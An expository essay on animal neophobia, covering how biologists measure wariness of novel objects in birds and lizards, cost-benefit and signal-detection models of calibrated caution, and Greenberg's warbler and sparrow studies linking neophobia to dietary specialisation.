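# Animal neophobia and how much caution novelty deserves

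## What neophobia is and how it is measured

Neophobia is the avoidance of something, or a delay in approaching it, because it is new to the animal. Biologists have found it in insects, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals, and can produce it in the laboratory with simple objects. Lattin, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutive gene expression differs in three brain regions important for cognition*, caught 15 house sparrows in New Haven, Connecticut, and let them settle in captivity for eight weeks. After a night without food, each sparrow was given its usual dish, on some days plain and on others with an unfamiliar object, such as a red keychain coil wrapped round the dish, a green plastic egg on top of the food, or a blinking light above it. The sparrows took an average of 94 seconds to begin eating from the plain dish and 1,031 seconds, or about 17 minutes, when an unfamiliar object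 was present. In several of the trials with an object, the bird did not eat at all during the hour of filming.

The food was the same in both cases. The objects were harmless, but a sparrow cannot know that, and outside the laboratory a strange object beside food might be a trap.

Biologists disagree on the exact definition of neophobia. Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, contrast a loose usage, which covers any fear of new situations, with a strict one, which requires that an animal avoid a thing solely because it has never met that thing or anything like it. The strict usage exists because animals can also avoid unfamiliar things for reasons other than novelty. In their example, someone who hesitated in front of a three-headed dragon would be reacting to more than its newness. They also argue that nothing is ever wholly new to an animal, since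 it compares whatever it meets with past experience. In practice, researchers try to use objects whose novelty is the only plausible reason to avoid them.

### Why low neophobia is not curiosity

Neophilia, or attraction to new things, is a separate response from neophobia, so a bird with little neophobia is not necessarily curious. A sparrow that eats at once beside a keychain may be indifferent to it. An animal can also be both strongly wary and strongly curious, because different circumstances bring out the two responses.

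Tebbich and Teschke (2014), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, tested neophobia and neophilia in woodpecker finches on the Galápagos island of Santa Cruz. Eight of the birds came from the dry coastal zone, where food is scarce and unpredictable, and ten from a cloud forest about 15 kilometres away, where it is plentiful all year. To measure neophobia, the researchers put a loudspeaker next to the dish at the morning feed. It delayed the dry-zone birds by a median of 15 seconds and the forest birds by 5 seconds. To measure neophilia, they waited until the finches had eaten, took the food away and left a red toy car on the table. Six of the eight dry-zone finches touched the car within half an hour, compared with two of the ten forest finches. The dry-zone birds were thus both warier and more curious, whereas Tebbich and Teschke had predicted that they would be more curious but less wary. The samples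 were small, and the difference in how many birds touched the car fell just short of statistical significance, although the difference in how quickly they touched it was significant.

Wary animals do not necessarily explore less. In *The temporal dependence of exploration on neotic style in birds*, O'Hara, Mioduszewska and colleagues (2017) trained crows, parrots and their relatives to choose between two pictures on a touchscreen, one of which earned a reward. They sometimes replaced the unrewarded picture with one the bird had never seen. Birds that were slow to approach the screen chose the new pictures about as often as fast birds did, but later in their training. Wariness also changes with age. In *Relationships between juvenile object exploration and ecological specialisation in songbirds*, Greenberg (1999) describes how young songbirds often approach and handle almost anything new,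 then hesitate at new objects once they are independent, even those beside good food.

The two measurements differ in their use of food. When a strange object sits next to a hungry bird's dish, the bird still has the food as a reason to approach, so any extra delay reflects wariness. Without food, the only reason to approach is interest in the new thing, as Dusang, Henry and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia*. The separation is not perfect, because a bird that approaches may still be wary. In the blue tit experiments of *Energy Reserves, Information Need and a Pinch of Personality Determine Decision-Making*, the researchers placed a coloured pyramid on a perch away from the food and took an approach to mean only that attraction had outweighed wariness.

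### Kinds of neophobia

Dorfman and colleagues describe and criticise a common scheme that sorts neophobia into five kinds by what the animal avoids: objects, food, places, predators and other members of its own species.

A sparrow that will not eat beside a plastic egg shows object neophobia. Food neophobia is reluctance to eat a new food. Szabo and Ringler (2022), in *Fear of the new?*, tested it in tokay geckos, nocturnal lizards from South-East Asia, by holding out prey in long forceps and timing how long the geckos took to strike. The prey was sometimes a cricket, the geckos' regular food, and sometimes a mealworm or a young locust. Some individuals keep refusing a new food long after their first hesitation has gone, which biologists call dietary conservatism. Place neophobia, also called spatial neophobia, is reluctance to enter an unfamiliar place. Dusang and colleagues measured it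 by putting a sparrow's food in the cage next door, opening the divider about five centimetres and timing how long the bird took to go through. Predator neophobia is wariness of an unfamiliar predator, or of its smell or sound, and social neophobia is wariness of unfamiliar individuals.

These labels describe what the experimenter presents better than they describe why the animal avoids it. Dorfman and colleagues give the example of a raven avoiding a scarecrow. This could be object neophobia, but a scarecrow also looks like a person, and nobody knows whether the raven is avoiding a new object or a possible predator. Place neophobia is ambiguous in the same way, since an animal that hesitates to enter new ground may fear the predators it could meet there. It is also uncertain whether the kinds of neophobia belong together. The sparrows that were slow to eat beside a new object were not reliably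 the ones that were slow to enter the new cage, and Greggor, Thornton and Clayton, in *Neophobia is not only avoidance*, think it is unclear what the tests measure.

### The novel object test

Most of the evidence on neophobia comes from the novel object test, which compares how long an animal takes to reach familiar food with and without a new object beside it. In *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025) used the test on 1,439 birds of 136 species in laboratories, zoos and the field, as part of the ManyBirds Project collaboration.

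In the control trial the bird gets its usual food in its usual bowl, and the researchers time how long it takes to touch the food. In the test trial they do the same with a new object 10 to 20 centimetres from the bowl. Miller and colleagues had collaborators build objects between a third and a half of the bird's size, partly shiny and coloured blue, yellow, green and red. No part could look like an eye, because a bird might take eyes for a predator. The two trials normally took place within 48 hours of each other, usually on separate days, and some birds had the control first while others had the object first. The score is a subtraction:

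neophobia score = time to touch the food with the object − time to touch it without the object

For the average New Haven sparrow, timed to its first meal rather than its first touch, this gives 1,031 − 94 = 937 seconds. The subtraction matters because animals differ in how quickly they go to food. Suppose one bird takes 10 seconds with the plain bowl and 40 seconds with the object, while another takes 100 and 130. The slower bird may be less hungry or more sluggish, but the object delayed each bird by 30 seconds.

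Greenberg also suggests ways to check whether novelty is causing the delay. The disturbance of placing the object could itself delay the bird, so he recommends timing the bird again immediately after removing the object. If novelty is the cause, the delay should also shrink as the object becomes familiar, a process called habituation. A difference between two species that appears with many unrelated objects is more likely to come from novelty than from some feature of one object.

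The test needs a time limit, and some animals do not eat before it runs out. In the first round of the ManyBirds tests, only 65% of birds touched the food while the object was there. For the other 35%, the researchers learned only that the delay was longer than the trial. Researchers commonly give such animals the maximum score. Szabo and Ringler, for instance, recorded 60 seconds for any gecko that had not struck within a minute. But a gecko that would have struck after 61 seconds then gets the same score as one that would never have struck. Kimball and Lattin (2024), in *The "Seven Deadly Sins" of Neophobia Experimental Design*, count arbitrary thresholds among the field's common errors. Lattin and colleagues avoided the problem with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It estimates the rate at which birds that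 have not yet eaten begin to eat, without assigning a feeding time to birds that never fed. With a strange object present, that rate was about a fifth of its normal value.

Hunger can also distort the score. A bird that is not hungry will be slow to approach food whatever lies beside it, and an observer who saw only the test trial would call it neophobic. The grackles in *Behavioral flexibility in an invasive bird is independent of other behaviors* often failed to come to the table in control trials too, which points to a lack of appetite rather than fear. Extreme eagerness also makes the score misleading. In an experiment on house sparrows caught at different times of year, one group tested in July reached the dish within seconds with or without an object, and so would score close to zero, though a group tested in a later July did not behave this way. Subtracting the control time does not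 correct for such eagerness, because birds that eager show no delay even if they are wary. Researchers therefore fast the birds overnight or test them at the main feed of the day, and keep the two trials close together.

Stress can affect whether birds habituate to an object. In an experiment on wild-caught European starlings, birds ordinarily got used to an object they saw repeatedly, but not when researchers restrained them for 15 minutes beforehand. Starlings that had just gone through three weeks of daily disturbances were no more neophobic than the others at the start, and they habituated even after restraint. A score from a repeated test can therefore depend on what happened to the bird shortly before the test and in the preceding weeks. Company also matters. Miller and colleagues expected birds in groups to be bolder, but found that they were slower to touch the food than birds on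 their own.

### Two ways of being wrong

An animal that meets something new can err by approaching something harmful, which is a miss, or by avoiding something harmless, which is a false alarm. A miss may kill the animal, while a false alarm usually means losing a meal. Szabo and Ringler give this difference as the reason animals generally err on the side of caution. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how cautious they should be.

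A little arithmetic helps. Let p be the probability that a new thing is harmful, B the gain from approaching a safe one and L the loss from approaching a harmful one. If the animal will meet the thing only once, approaching pays on average when

(1 − p)B > pL, that is, when p < B / (B + L).

Suppose the loss from approaching a harmful thing is 19 times the gain from approaching a harmless one. Approaching is then worthwhile only if fewer than one new thing in 20 is harmful. If one in ten is harmful, the animal does best to avoid them all, even though nine out of ten refusals will be false alarms. If only one in a hundred is harmful, it does better to approach. Calibrated caution means avoiding novelty only as far as the probability and severity of harm justify, given the benefits forgone. A high rate of false alarms is therefore not by itself a sign of bad calibration. The calculation also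 changes if the animal will meet the thing again, because one trial then gives it information it can use later.

A novel object test alone cannot show whether an animal's caution is well calibrated. Plastic eggs and toy cars do not hurt birds, so every delay in these experiments is a false alarm, and no bird can make the opposite mistake of approaching something dangerous. Whether a sparrow is sensible to wait 16 extra minutes depends on how often strange objects near food are dangerous where sparrows live, and on how much a hungry sparrow would gain from 16 minutes of feeding.

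Artificial agents, such as robots and software assistants, can make the same two mistakes in out-of-distribution situations, meaning ones unlike those in their training data. They may act when they should hold back, or hold back when it is safe to act.

Neophobia varies widely between species, between populations of one species, and between individuals caught at the same feeder. To explain which conditions favour caution, biologists have pointed to danger, specialised ways of life, the trade-offs in gathering information, and each animal's past experience. These explanations sometimes lead to different predictions. It is harder to determine whether animals' caution suits the risks they face, or whether they are often too cautious or not cautious enough. The answers also affect how much we can learn from animals about how cautious an artificial agent should be.

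## The view that caution follows danger

The most direct explanation of neophobia is that ignoring a real danger harms an animal more than avoiding something harmless. An animal that is wary of anything strange loses a little each time, by missing or delaying a meal, but it escapes a rare disaster. Biologists who study animal behaviour call this the life–dinner principle, since it is better to miss a dinner than to lose a life, as Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues explain in *The evolution of error* (2013).

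Such insurance makes most sense for new things. An animal can learn to avoid a familiar danger if it survived the first encounter, and natural selection can give it an inborn fear of dangers that its ancestors often met. These fears can be broad, and Dorfman and colleagues point out that an inexperienced animal is safer if it is wary of every long, slithering creature than if it fears a single venomous species. But an animal has no specific fear to rely on when a danger is unlike anything that it or its ancestors have met. A general wariness of the unfamiliar is then its only protection in the first encounter, which could kill it.

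### The rule for a single encounter

Suppose a bird finds a strange berry of a kind it will never see again. Let p be the probability that the berry is harmful, B the benefit of eating it if it is safe, and L the loss if it is harmful. The bird should eat the berry only if the expected gain, (1 − p)B, exceeds the expected loss, pL, which happens when p is below B/(B + L).

Now let the gain be 1 unit and the loss 50, which makes the threshold 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose 3% of strange berries are harmful. If 100 birds each ate one, 97 would gain 1 unit and three would lose 50, leaving the group 53 units worse off than if all had refused. Refusing is therefore the right policy for each bird, even though 97% of the berries are harmless.

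The highest risk of harm at which a bird should still eat a berry falls quickly as the two errors become unequal. If a harmful berry would hurt the bird as much as a safe one would benefit it, the bird should eat whenever the berry is more likely safe than not. If the loss is twice the gain, the threshold drops from 50% to 33%; at ten times it is 9%, and at 100 times it is 1%. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) derive the same threshold from a more general model as 1/(1 + z), where z is the ratio of the losses from the two errors. They stress that moving from equal losses to slightly unequal ones changes behaviour more than moving from a large inequality to an enormous one. Under the danger view, strange objects therefore don't have to be deadly to justify caution, and a berry that makes a bird sick for a day may be enough.

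B and L must be measured in the same units to be compared. Biologists normally use the effect on an animal's lifetime survival and reproduction, as the model in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* does for an animal that must choose between fleeing and staying put. Measured this way, a meal is worth more to a hungrier animal. Small birds forage more riskily as evening approaches, according to Johnson and colleagues, because they need enough energy to last the night. If the strange berry is worth 1 unit to a well-fed bird but 5 units to a starving one, the starving bird's threshold is 5/55, or about 9%. At a 3% risk, a bird should therefore refuse the berry when well fed but eat it when starving.

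### The smoke detector principle

The idea that frequent false alarms can be a sign of good design is best known from medicine. The body defends itself with coughing, vomiting, pain and anxiety, and it often does so when nothing is wrong. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, compares these defences to smoke alarms. We put up with false alarms from burnt toast because an alarm that stayed silent in a real fire would be much worse.

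In Nesse's example, a person hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and staying when there is a lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a lion exceeds the loss from fleeing divided by the loss from an undefended attack, which is 100/10,000, or 1%. Someone who flees from noises that carry exactly that risk will flee needlessly 99 times out of 100 and still be behaving sensibly. This is the same rule as the one for berries. A bird that refuses a berry loses the meal, B, and a bird that eats a harmful berry ends up worse off by B + L than if it had eaten a safe one. The ratio is again B/(B + L).

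Nesse's version is useful because neophobia often takes the form of delay rather than refusal. Most of the New Haven sparrows eventually ate beside the keychain or the plastic egg, after waiting many minutes. A bird loses less by waiting than by going without food. Suppose the loss from waiting is a tenth of a unit, the loss from meeting a danger is 50 units, and any danger will show itself during the wait. A bird that would otherwise have eaten at once should then wait if more than one strange object in 500 is dangerous. If waiting reveals only half of the dangers, the threshold is one in 250. On these assumptions, a sparrow could be right to hesitate at almost everything unfamiliar, and a long delay in a novel object test would be weak evidence that it thinks the object is probably harmful.

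Blocking a defence usually does no harm. Nesse notes that this is why doctors can usually relieve a cough or a fever safely, and why they occasionally cause a disaster, such as pneumonia after they suppress a surgical patient's cough too thoroughly. The same would hold for neophobia, which makes the insurance view hard to test. If a biologist could switch off a sparrow's wariness and watch the bird for a week, it would probably be better fed. The harm would appear only in a large number of sparrows, or over a long time.

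### Reading an imperfect cue

The berry rule treats every strange thing alike, but animals usually have some information about what they meet. A new berry may smell like a familiar one. Dorfman and colleagues point out that nobody stung by a scorpion would willingly pet a slightly smaller one. These cues can be wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, gives the best way to use them.

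The useful measure of a cue is its likelihood ratio: how often harmful things produce the cue, divided by how often safe things do. A ratio above 1 is a warning and a ratio below 1 is reassuring. Before the bird notices the cue, the odds of harm against safety are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, noticing the cue multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. In terms of odds, the berry rule is to approach only if the odds of harm are below B/L. Putting the two together, the bird should approach only if

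likelihood ratio < ((1 − p)/p) × (B/L).

If 10% of strange things are harmful and the loss is again 50 times the gain, the right-hand side is 9 × 1/50, or 0.18. The bird should approach only if safe things produce the cue more than about five and a half times as often as harmful things do. If 80% of safe berries and 10% of harmful ones smell of a familiar fruit, the likelihood ratio is 0.125, and the bird should eat. If 60% of safe berries and 20% of harmful ones have the smell, the ratio is 0.33, and the bird should not eat. In this second case, the smell cuts the probability of harm from 10% to under 4%, which is still above the bird's threshold of 2%.

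Both parts of the formula matter. If the two errors were equally bad, the limit would be 9 instead of 0.18, and the bird should avoid only things whose cue is at least nine times as common among harmful things as among safe ones. The limit is this high because harmful things are rare. When only one thing in ten is harmful, a thing with a cue five times as common among harmful things is still more likely to be safe than harmful. McKay and Efferson criticise some writers on the subject for treating a likelihood ratio of 1 as the natural dividing line, which is correct only if harm and safety are equally likely to begin with.

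The formula also defines precisely what it means for an animal to be neophobic by default. With a loss 50 times the gain, the limit equals 1 when about 2% of strange things are harmful. Above that rate, a bird should stay away unless it finds something reassuring, while below it the bird should approach unless it finds something alarming. A modest change in the danger of the surroundings can therefore reverse what an animal does when it has no information about an object.

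How well the cue separates harmful things from safe ones matters as much as the danger. Suppose the cue is something like the strength of a bitter smell, which follows one bell curve for harmful things and another for safe things. Harmful things smell stronger on average, but the curves overlap. The table varies only the distance between the curves. It uses the earlier figures (10% of things harmful, a loss of 50 against a gain of 1) and assumes that the bird follows the best rule in each case.

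| Distance between the curves, in standard deviations | Safe things avoided | Harmful things approached | Average gain per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1.3% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 44% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 18% | 1.9% | 0.65 |

The bird with the poorest cue avoids nearly nine in ten safe things and does hardly better than if it refused everything, while the bird with the best cue avoids fewer than one in five. Both face the same danger and stakes, and both behave optimally, but the first would look far more neophobic in a novel object test. A high score may therefore result from poor information rather than dangerous surroundings.

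Danger can also favour sharper senses instead of greater caution. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* presents a mathematical model in which both can evolve together. The animal can make two errors, eating something harmful or refusing something safe, and the loss from each is weighted by how often the occasion for it arises. How far the animal leans towards caution depends on the difference between the two weighted losses, and how much it invests in telling harmful from harmless depends on their sum. Where poisonous food is common and a missed meal is also ruinous, the two may be nearly equal, which gives the animal little reason to lean towards caution, but their sum is large, which makes good discrimination very valuable.

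### Error management theory

In 2000 the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss named this kind of reasoning error management theory and applied it to human judgement. Their example was courtship, where, as Johnson and colleagues summarise it, men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest and women tend to underestimate men's intention to commit. Haselton and Buss argued that each tendency guards against the error that was more harmful for that sex over evolutionary history. The theory holds that when people or animals must decide under uncertainty, and one error has regularly done more harm than the other, natural selection will favour a bias towards the less harmful error.

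Johnson and colleagues, who include Haselton, think the theory applies almost everywhere. They expect biases to be the norm in the animal world because two kinds of error will almost never have been equally harmful over evolutionary time. They list more than a dozen works that use the same logic, from Pascal's wager on the existence of God to studies of how states judge their enemies' intentions, and note that few of these cited each other. So much independent agreement is good evidence that the arithmetic is right. It is much weaker evidence about any particular animal, because the arithmetic is consistent with a bird that inherited its caution, one that learned it, and one that is more cautious than is good for it.

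Two of the works on their list come closer to neophobia. Bouskila and Blumstein modelled animals that must feed where there are predators and can judge the danger only roughly. They found a "zone of tolerance" in which an animal that overestimates the danger loses a little food but does better than one that underestimates it and risks being eaten. Foster and Kokko modelled animals that hear a noise and may hide. Selection favoured hiding even when a predator only occasionally caused the noise, because hiding unnecessarily does little harm. They assumed nothing about what the animal thinks, so the model applies to bacteria as well as birds.

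*An ecological framework of neophobia*, a review by Crane, Brown and colleagues (2019), applies both error management theory and signal detection theory to neophobia, and names high risk and high uncertainty as its two main drivers. If an animal's surroundings become more dangerous and harder to interpret, but it still requires as much evidence of danger before responding, it will fail to respond to some new threats, and some of those failures will be harmful. The remedy is to respond on less evidence, and an animal that responds to unfamiliar things on very little evidence is neophobic. The review draws a parallel with the immune system, in which allergy resembles a false alarm because the body attacks something new but harmless.

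The usual short version of the view, that caution follows danger, leaves out uncertainty, which deserves as much attention here as risk. As the table above shows, an animal that cannot tell harmful things from harmless ones will avoid a great deal even if its surroundings are no more dangerous than its neighbour's.

### The Dangerous Niche Hypothesis

The Dangerous Niche Hypothesis extends the reasoning behind the single-encounter rule from one animal's choice to differences between species. A niche is the conditions and resources that a species lives on. According to the hypothesis, neophobia is stronger where unfamiliar things are more often dangerous. Mettke-Hofmann, Winkler and colleagues (2013), in *Migratory New World Blackbirds (Icterids) Are More Neophobic than Closely Related Resident Icterids*, set out its central predictions, that species that live in dangerous habitats or eat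 potentially dangerous foods should be highly neophobic.

This view also predicts that generalists, species that use many foods or habitats, should be wary of novelty. A generalist meets more unfamiliar situations than a specialist does, especially if it lives near people, and therefore more unfamiliar dangers, including traps and poison. Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues cite ravens, house sparrows, rats and shiny cowbirds, all generalists that people have persecuted and that are very wary of new things. These examples are suggestive, but they prove little without a count of the persecuted species that are not wary.

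Migratory birds should also be more neophobic than birds that stay in one place all year. A resident learns which changes in its surroundings matter, for example whether the machinery or bags that farmers leave in fields are dangerous. A migrant spends only a few months in its winter quarters, and what it learned elsewhere may not apply there. Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues suggest that migrants may also hold back and watch what residents do. A resident also has more to gain from approaching a new source of food quickly, because it may get there before its competitors and secure its place in the area, whereas a migrant will soon leave. A finding that migrants are warier, such as the one Miller and colleagues reported in their 136 species, would therefore support the cost-and-benefit reasoning as a whole, but would not show that danger is the part that matters.

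Miller and colleagues derive two more predictions from the Dangerous Niche Hypothesis. The first is that larger birds will be less neophobic, because they have fewer predators. Life history theory, which relates behaviour to how fast a species lives and breeds, predicts the opposite, because large birds tend to live long and breed slowly, so they have more to lose by taking risks. The second prediction is that domesticated birds will be less neophobic than wild ones, because people have removed most unpredictable dangers from their lives. Life history theory predicts the same, since people have also bred domestic animals to reproduce fast. A difference between wild and domestic birds would therefore not show which theory is right.

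Dorfman and colleagues describe studies in which domesticated rats and birds were less neophobic than their wild counterparts, although both grew up in captivity under the same conditions. The difference is therefore probably inborn. It fits the danger view, under which animals should lose caution they no longer need. But it would also appear if breeders had simply preferred animals that were easy to handle, regardless of how much danger the animals faced.

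The berry rule depends on the probability that a new thing is harmful and the size of the loss if it is. A lake full of pike is dangerous for a minnow, but if the minnow reliably recognises pike, they are no reason to avoid an unfamiliar pebble. General danger should increase neophobia only where some of the danger comes in unfamiliar forms, or where strange things are often a sign of danger nearby.

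Food may also be more valuable in a dangerous place. If the loss and the gain both double, from 50 and 1 to 100 and 2, the threshold stays the same. On Santa Cruz, woodpecker finches in the dry zone were warier than those in the cloud forest, even though food is scarcer in the dry zone and scarcity should have made them bolder. The dry zone may also be more dangerous, which could explain their caution, but without a measurement of the danger, that explanation would fit any result.

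The main weakness of the insurance view as an explanation of particular cases is that some ratio of loss to gain would justify any amount of caution, however extreme. A bird that refuses a berry when only one in 1,000 is harmful is right to do so if the loss is at least 999 times the gain, and biologists can seldom rule that out. The Dangerous Niche Hypothesis partly avoids this problem because it requires only a ranking of species by danger, which is easier to obtain than the values of p, B and L. That ranking can turn out not to match the ranking by neophobia, so the hypothesis can be tested.

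### Cautious action and exaggerated fear

Error management theorists often claim that unequal costs favour distorted beliefs as well as cautious behaviour, so that the animal overestimates how likely danger is. McKay and Efferson object that unequal costs justify only a bias in behaviour, meaning that the animal makes one kind of error more often than the other. A bias in belief, meaning that the animal's estimates differ systematically from what its evidence supports, needs a separate argument. Marshall, Trimmer, Houston and McNamara made the same objection in 2013.

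Each bird in the berry example refuses a berry that it correctly judges to be 97% likely to be safe, so it can be cautious without overestimating the danger. McKay and Efferson make the same point about coughing. A cough does little harm compared with disease, so frequent coughing doesn't imply that the body has misjudged the risk of disease.

An exaggerated belief about risk can even do harm when the decision rule is already cautious. Suppose a bird refuses strange berries if it believes more than 2% are harmful, but it believes every risk is three times as high as it is. When 1% of the berries are harmful, it believes 3% are and refuses them. A bird with accurate beliefs would eat them and gain an average of 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 units each time. The 2% threshold already allows for a harmful berry doing more damage than a safe one does good, and the exaggeration allows for this again. The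 exaggeration never helps this bird, and it hurts whenever the true risk is between about 0.7% and 2%.

Overestimating danger can, however, produce the same behaviour as a cautious rule. A bird that avoids things only when it thinks they are more likely harmful than not, but overestimates the odds of harm 50-fold, will refuse the same berries as the accurate bird with the 2% threshold. McKay and Efferson prove more generally that the same cautious behaviour can come from an inflated estimate of the probability of danger, an inflated estimate of how bad the danger would be, or countless combinations of the two. A novel object test records only behaviour, so it cannot show whether a neophobic sparrow overestimates the danger.

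An experimenter could tell the two birds apart by changing the stakes. When the meal becomes five times as valuable, the accurate bird raises its threshold to 9%. The other bird keeps refusing as before unless its exaggeration happens to change by the right amount. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, ran roughly this kind of experiment on people. About 670 participants in Zurich guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. They knew that red had a probability of one in three, and each received a private hint that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions, a guess won or lost 3 Swiss francs whichever state was true. In others, the stakes were 6 francs if the state was red, so missing red cost twice as much as missing blue.

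Higher stakes for red led people to guess red much more often, as the cost-based rule requires. The researchers also tried to provoke a distorted belief. In some sessions they described the outcomes in the red state as rewards and punishments that someone was handing out, rather than as rises and falls in income. This was meant to trigger a supposed human tendency to suspect hidden agents, which may have evolved because failing to notice a hidden enemy was so dangerous. The wording had no detectable effect. The result is decent evidence that people can manage unequal costs through their choices alone, but poor evidence that inherited biases do not exist. A change of wording in a laboratory may be too weak to trigger such a bias, and Efferson and colleagues found in their own model that a moderate bias in belief can be hard to detect in people's behavior.

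Johnson and colleagues reply that animals often cannot form accurate beliefs. An animal cannot keep reliable statistics on rare events, particularly fatal ones, and even if it could, the calculation would be demanding for its brain. A built-in bias may need less processing and work faster. It may also be easier to evolve, because selection can only work with the machinery an animal already has and cannot take a population through a worse design to reach a better one. They add that decades of psychological experiments have shown that people are far from ideal reasoners.

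The reply is sound, but it concedes most of the objection. McKay and Efferson had already said that selection could favour a distorted belief if something prevented accurate ones, and complained that the theory's advocates had not mentioned this condition. They also saw a tension in how evolutionary psychologists might use the theory. Many in that field hold that the mind consists of specialised parts that selection has tuned separately, but the more freely selection can tune a part, the less reason there is to expect it to be inaccurate. The remaining explanation is that accurate estimates would need brain tissue that takes too many resources to maintain, but nobody in this exchange measured those resources.

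None of this undermines the insurance account of neophobia, because neophobia is avoidance, and avoidance is justified whatever the animal believes if wrongly approaching something does more harm than wrongly avoiding it. The dispute matters more when conditions change. A bird that is cautious because it has estimated the danger correctly should relax as it learns that its surroundings have become safer, whereas a bird that relies on a fixed exaggeration will keep guarding against dangers that have gone.

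## The view that caution follows a specialised way of life

The danger view explains an animal's caution by what it could lose from new things, while Russell Greenberg, an ornithologist at the Smithsonian Institution, explained it by the animal's way of life. He began by noting that some birds ignore food they could easily eat. *Ecological Plasticity, Neophobia, and Resource Use in Birds* (Greenberg, 1990) cites Wright's study of small islands in Lake Gatun, Panama, where only a few forest bird species remained. These birds had hundreds fewer competitors and more insects to eat than mainland birds, yet they were no more abundant. Wright attributed this to feeding habits too fixed for the birds to take advantage of these conditions.

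Greenberg suspected that fear might keep such habits fixed. He wanted to explain ecological plasticity, which is how wide a range of foods and habitats a bird uses and how readily it takes up new ones. Biologists usually attributed plasticity to better learning or larger brains. Greenberg thought this emphasis reflected humans' interest in their own large brains, and noted that animals that seem to differ in ability often differ in their emotional response to the task. For example, a bird may never learn to catch insects at a lamp because it is afraid of the lamp.

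### How wariness could keep a specialist specialised

Greenberg called his proposal the Neophobia Threshold Hypothesis. A hungry bird that finds food beside something strange is both attracted and afraid, so it repeatedly approaches and withdraws. The stronger its initial fear, the more likely it is to leave before getting used to the strange thing. Each time it leaves, it loses a chance to learn about a new food or feeding place.

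These losses add up. Suppose two birds each meet 40 new sources of food in a year, a quarter of them worth using again. If one bird tries half of them, it adds five useful foods to its diet. If the other tries one in 20, it adds one every two years. Greenberg describes neophobia as slowing the expansion of a bird's diet rather than preventing it, because even a very wary bird can get used to a new thing if it meets it often enough.

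If Greenberg is right, natural selection could make a species more or less specialised just by changing the strength of its neophobia, long before its bill or gut changed. He thought there was enough inherited variation for selection to act on, because laboratory rats differ from wild rats in neophobia and dog breeds differ from one another.

### The warblers and sparrows

Greenberg developed the idea by studying two closely related warblers, small songbirds that spend the winter in Panama. Over three winters, chestnut-sided warblers were consistently the most specialised of the small birds that pick food from leaves. Bay-breasted warblers ate both insects and fruit, fed at many heights, and visited garbage cans, sewage outfalls and dog food dishes. He caught young birds of both species on their autumn migration and tested them in cages.

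In the first experiment, he gave the birds ten unfamiliar objects with mealworms hidden in them. The two species made almost the same number of approaches, an average of 5.6 for the chestnut-sided warblers and 5.5 for the bay-breasted. But the bay-breasted warblers tried to feed four times on average, and the chestnut-sided warblers only once. The chestnut-sided birds often stopped more than 7.5 centimetres away, or repeatedly came forward and retreated.

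The chestnut-sided warblers may not have expected food in such places, so in the second experiment Greenberg deprived the birds of food and then offered mealworms in plain view, in a familiar cup beside an unfamiliar object. He tested eight bay-breasted and seven chestnut-sided warblers with eight different objects. Both species fed in less than 30 seconds on average when there was no object, but the chestnut-sided warblers took longer than the bay-breasted to feed beside each of the eight objects.

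Further tests showed that the chestnut-sided warblers were not using the extra time to explore the objects. Repeated short exposure made them quicker to feed, but making them hungrier did not. This is some evidence against the danger view, since a hungrier bird should accept more risk. Greenberg (1983), in *The role of neophobia in determining the degree of foraging specialization*, also tested four other species of the same genus. He expected the species that breed in conifers to have more varied winter diets, and they were generally less neophobic than those that breed in broad-leaved trees.

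Because the hypothesis came from the warblers, they could not be an independent test of it. Greenberg therefore predicted, before testing either species, that swamp sparrows would be warier than song sparrows, because swamp sparrows mostly keep to shrubby marshes, whereas song sparrows live in many kinds of scrub and marsh, and often near people.

At a marsh in Alexandria, Virginia, he counted visits to a feeder for half an hour with unfamiliar objects around it and half an hour without. Over six kinds of object, song sparrows made 177 visits without the objects and 156 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Swamp sparrows made 168 visits without the objects and only 55 with them. Tests on nine caged song sparrows and 11 caged swamp sparrows showed a similar pattern. The song sparrows took 80 seconds to feed from a plain cup and an average of about 130 seconds beside the objects.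 The swamp sparrows took 43 seconds with the plain cup but averaged 420 seconds beside the objects.

The sparrow tests are strong evidence that these two species differ in the wild, but the bolder species in each pair was also the more opportunistic, and the song sparrow was used to living near people. In *Neophobia by the Lesser-Antillean Bullfinch, a Foraging Generalist, and the Bananaquit*, Webster and Lefebvre (2000) looked for a pair that differed mainly in diet. Both species are tame in Barbados and take sugar from hotel tables. The bullfinch has a thick bill and a varied diet, while the bananaquit has a curved bill and a brush-like tongue for drinking nectar.

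Webster and Lefebvre put out dishes of sugar water, disturbed the feeding birds, and timed their return with or without a new object beside the dish. Bullfinches returned faster than bananaquits, even though the food suited bananaquits better. But the bullfinches were also faster with the plain dish, and the object did not delay the bananaquits significantly more than it delayed the bullfinches. The experiment shows that the bananaquits, the specialists, were slower to return, but it gives only weak evidence that they were more afraid of novelty. The best evidence is that bananaquits sometimes failed to return within 20 minutes when an object was there, whereas bullfinches always returned.

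### What young birds learn to treat as familiar

Neophobia can preserve a bird's habits, but it does not explain how they form. Greenberg traced them to the period when young songbirds approach and handle almost anything. This exploration uses energy, may attract predators and exposes the bird to dangerous objects, so it probably brings some benefit. Greenberg proposed that it determines what the bird will later treat as familiar. Once the bird is independent and wary, it feeds readily around things it knows from this period and hesitates around everything else. The warier a species' adults are, the more these early weeks should matter.

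Greenberg raised chestnut-sided warblers, song sparrows and swamp sparrows from the nest and released them as fledglings into aviaries containing natural and artificial objects, chosen at random from a larger set. The fledglings visited the objects often and took them in their bills. After the birds became independent, he put food beside objects they had explored and beside objects they had never seen. All three species fed sooner beside the explored objects. The warblers still distinguished explored objects from unfamiliar ones up to four months after the rearing period.

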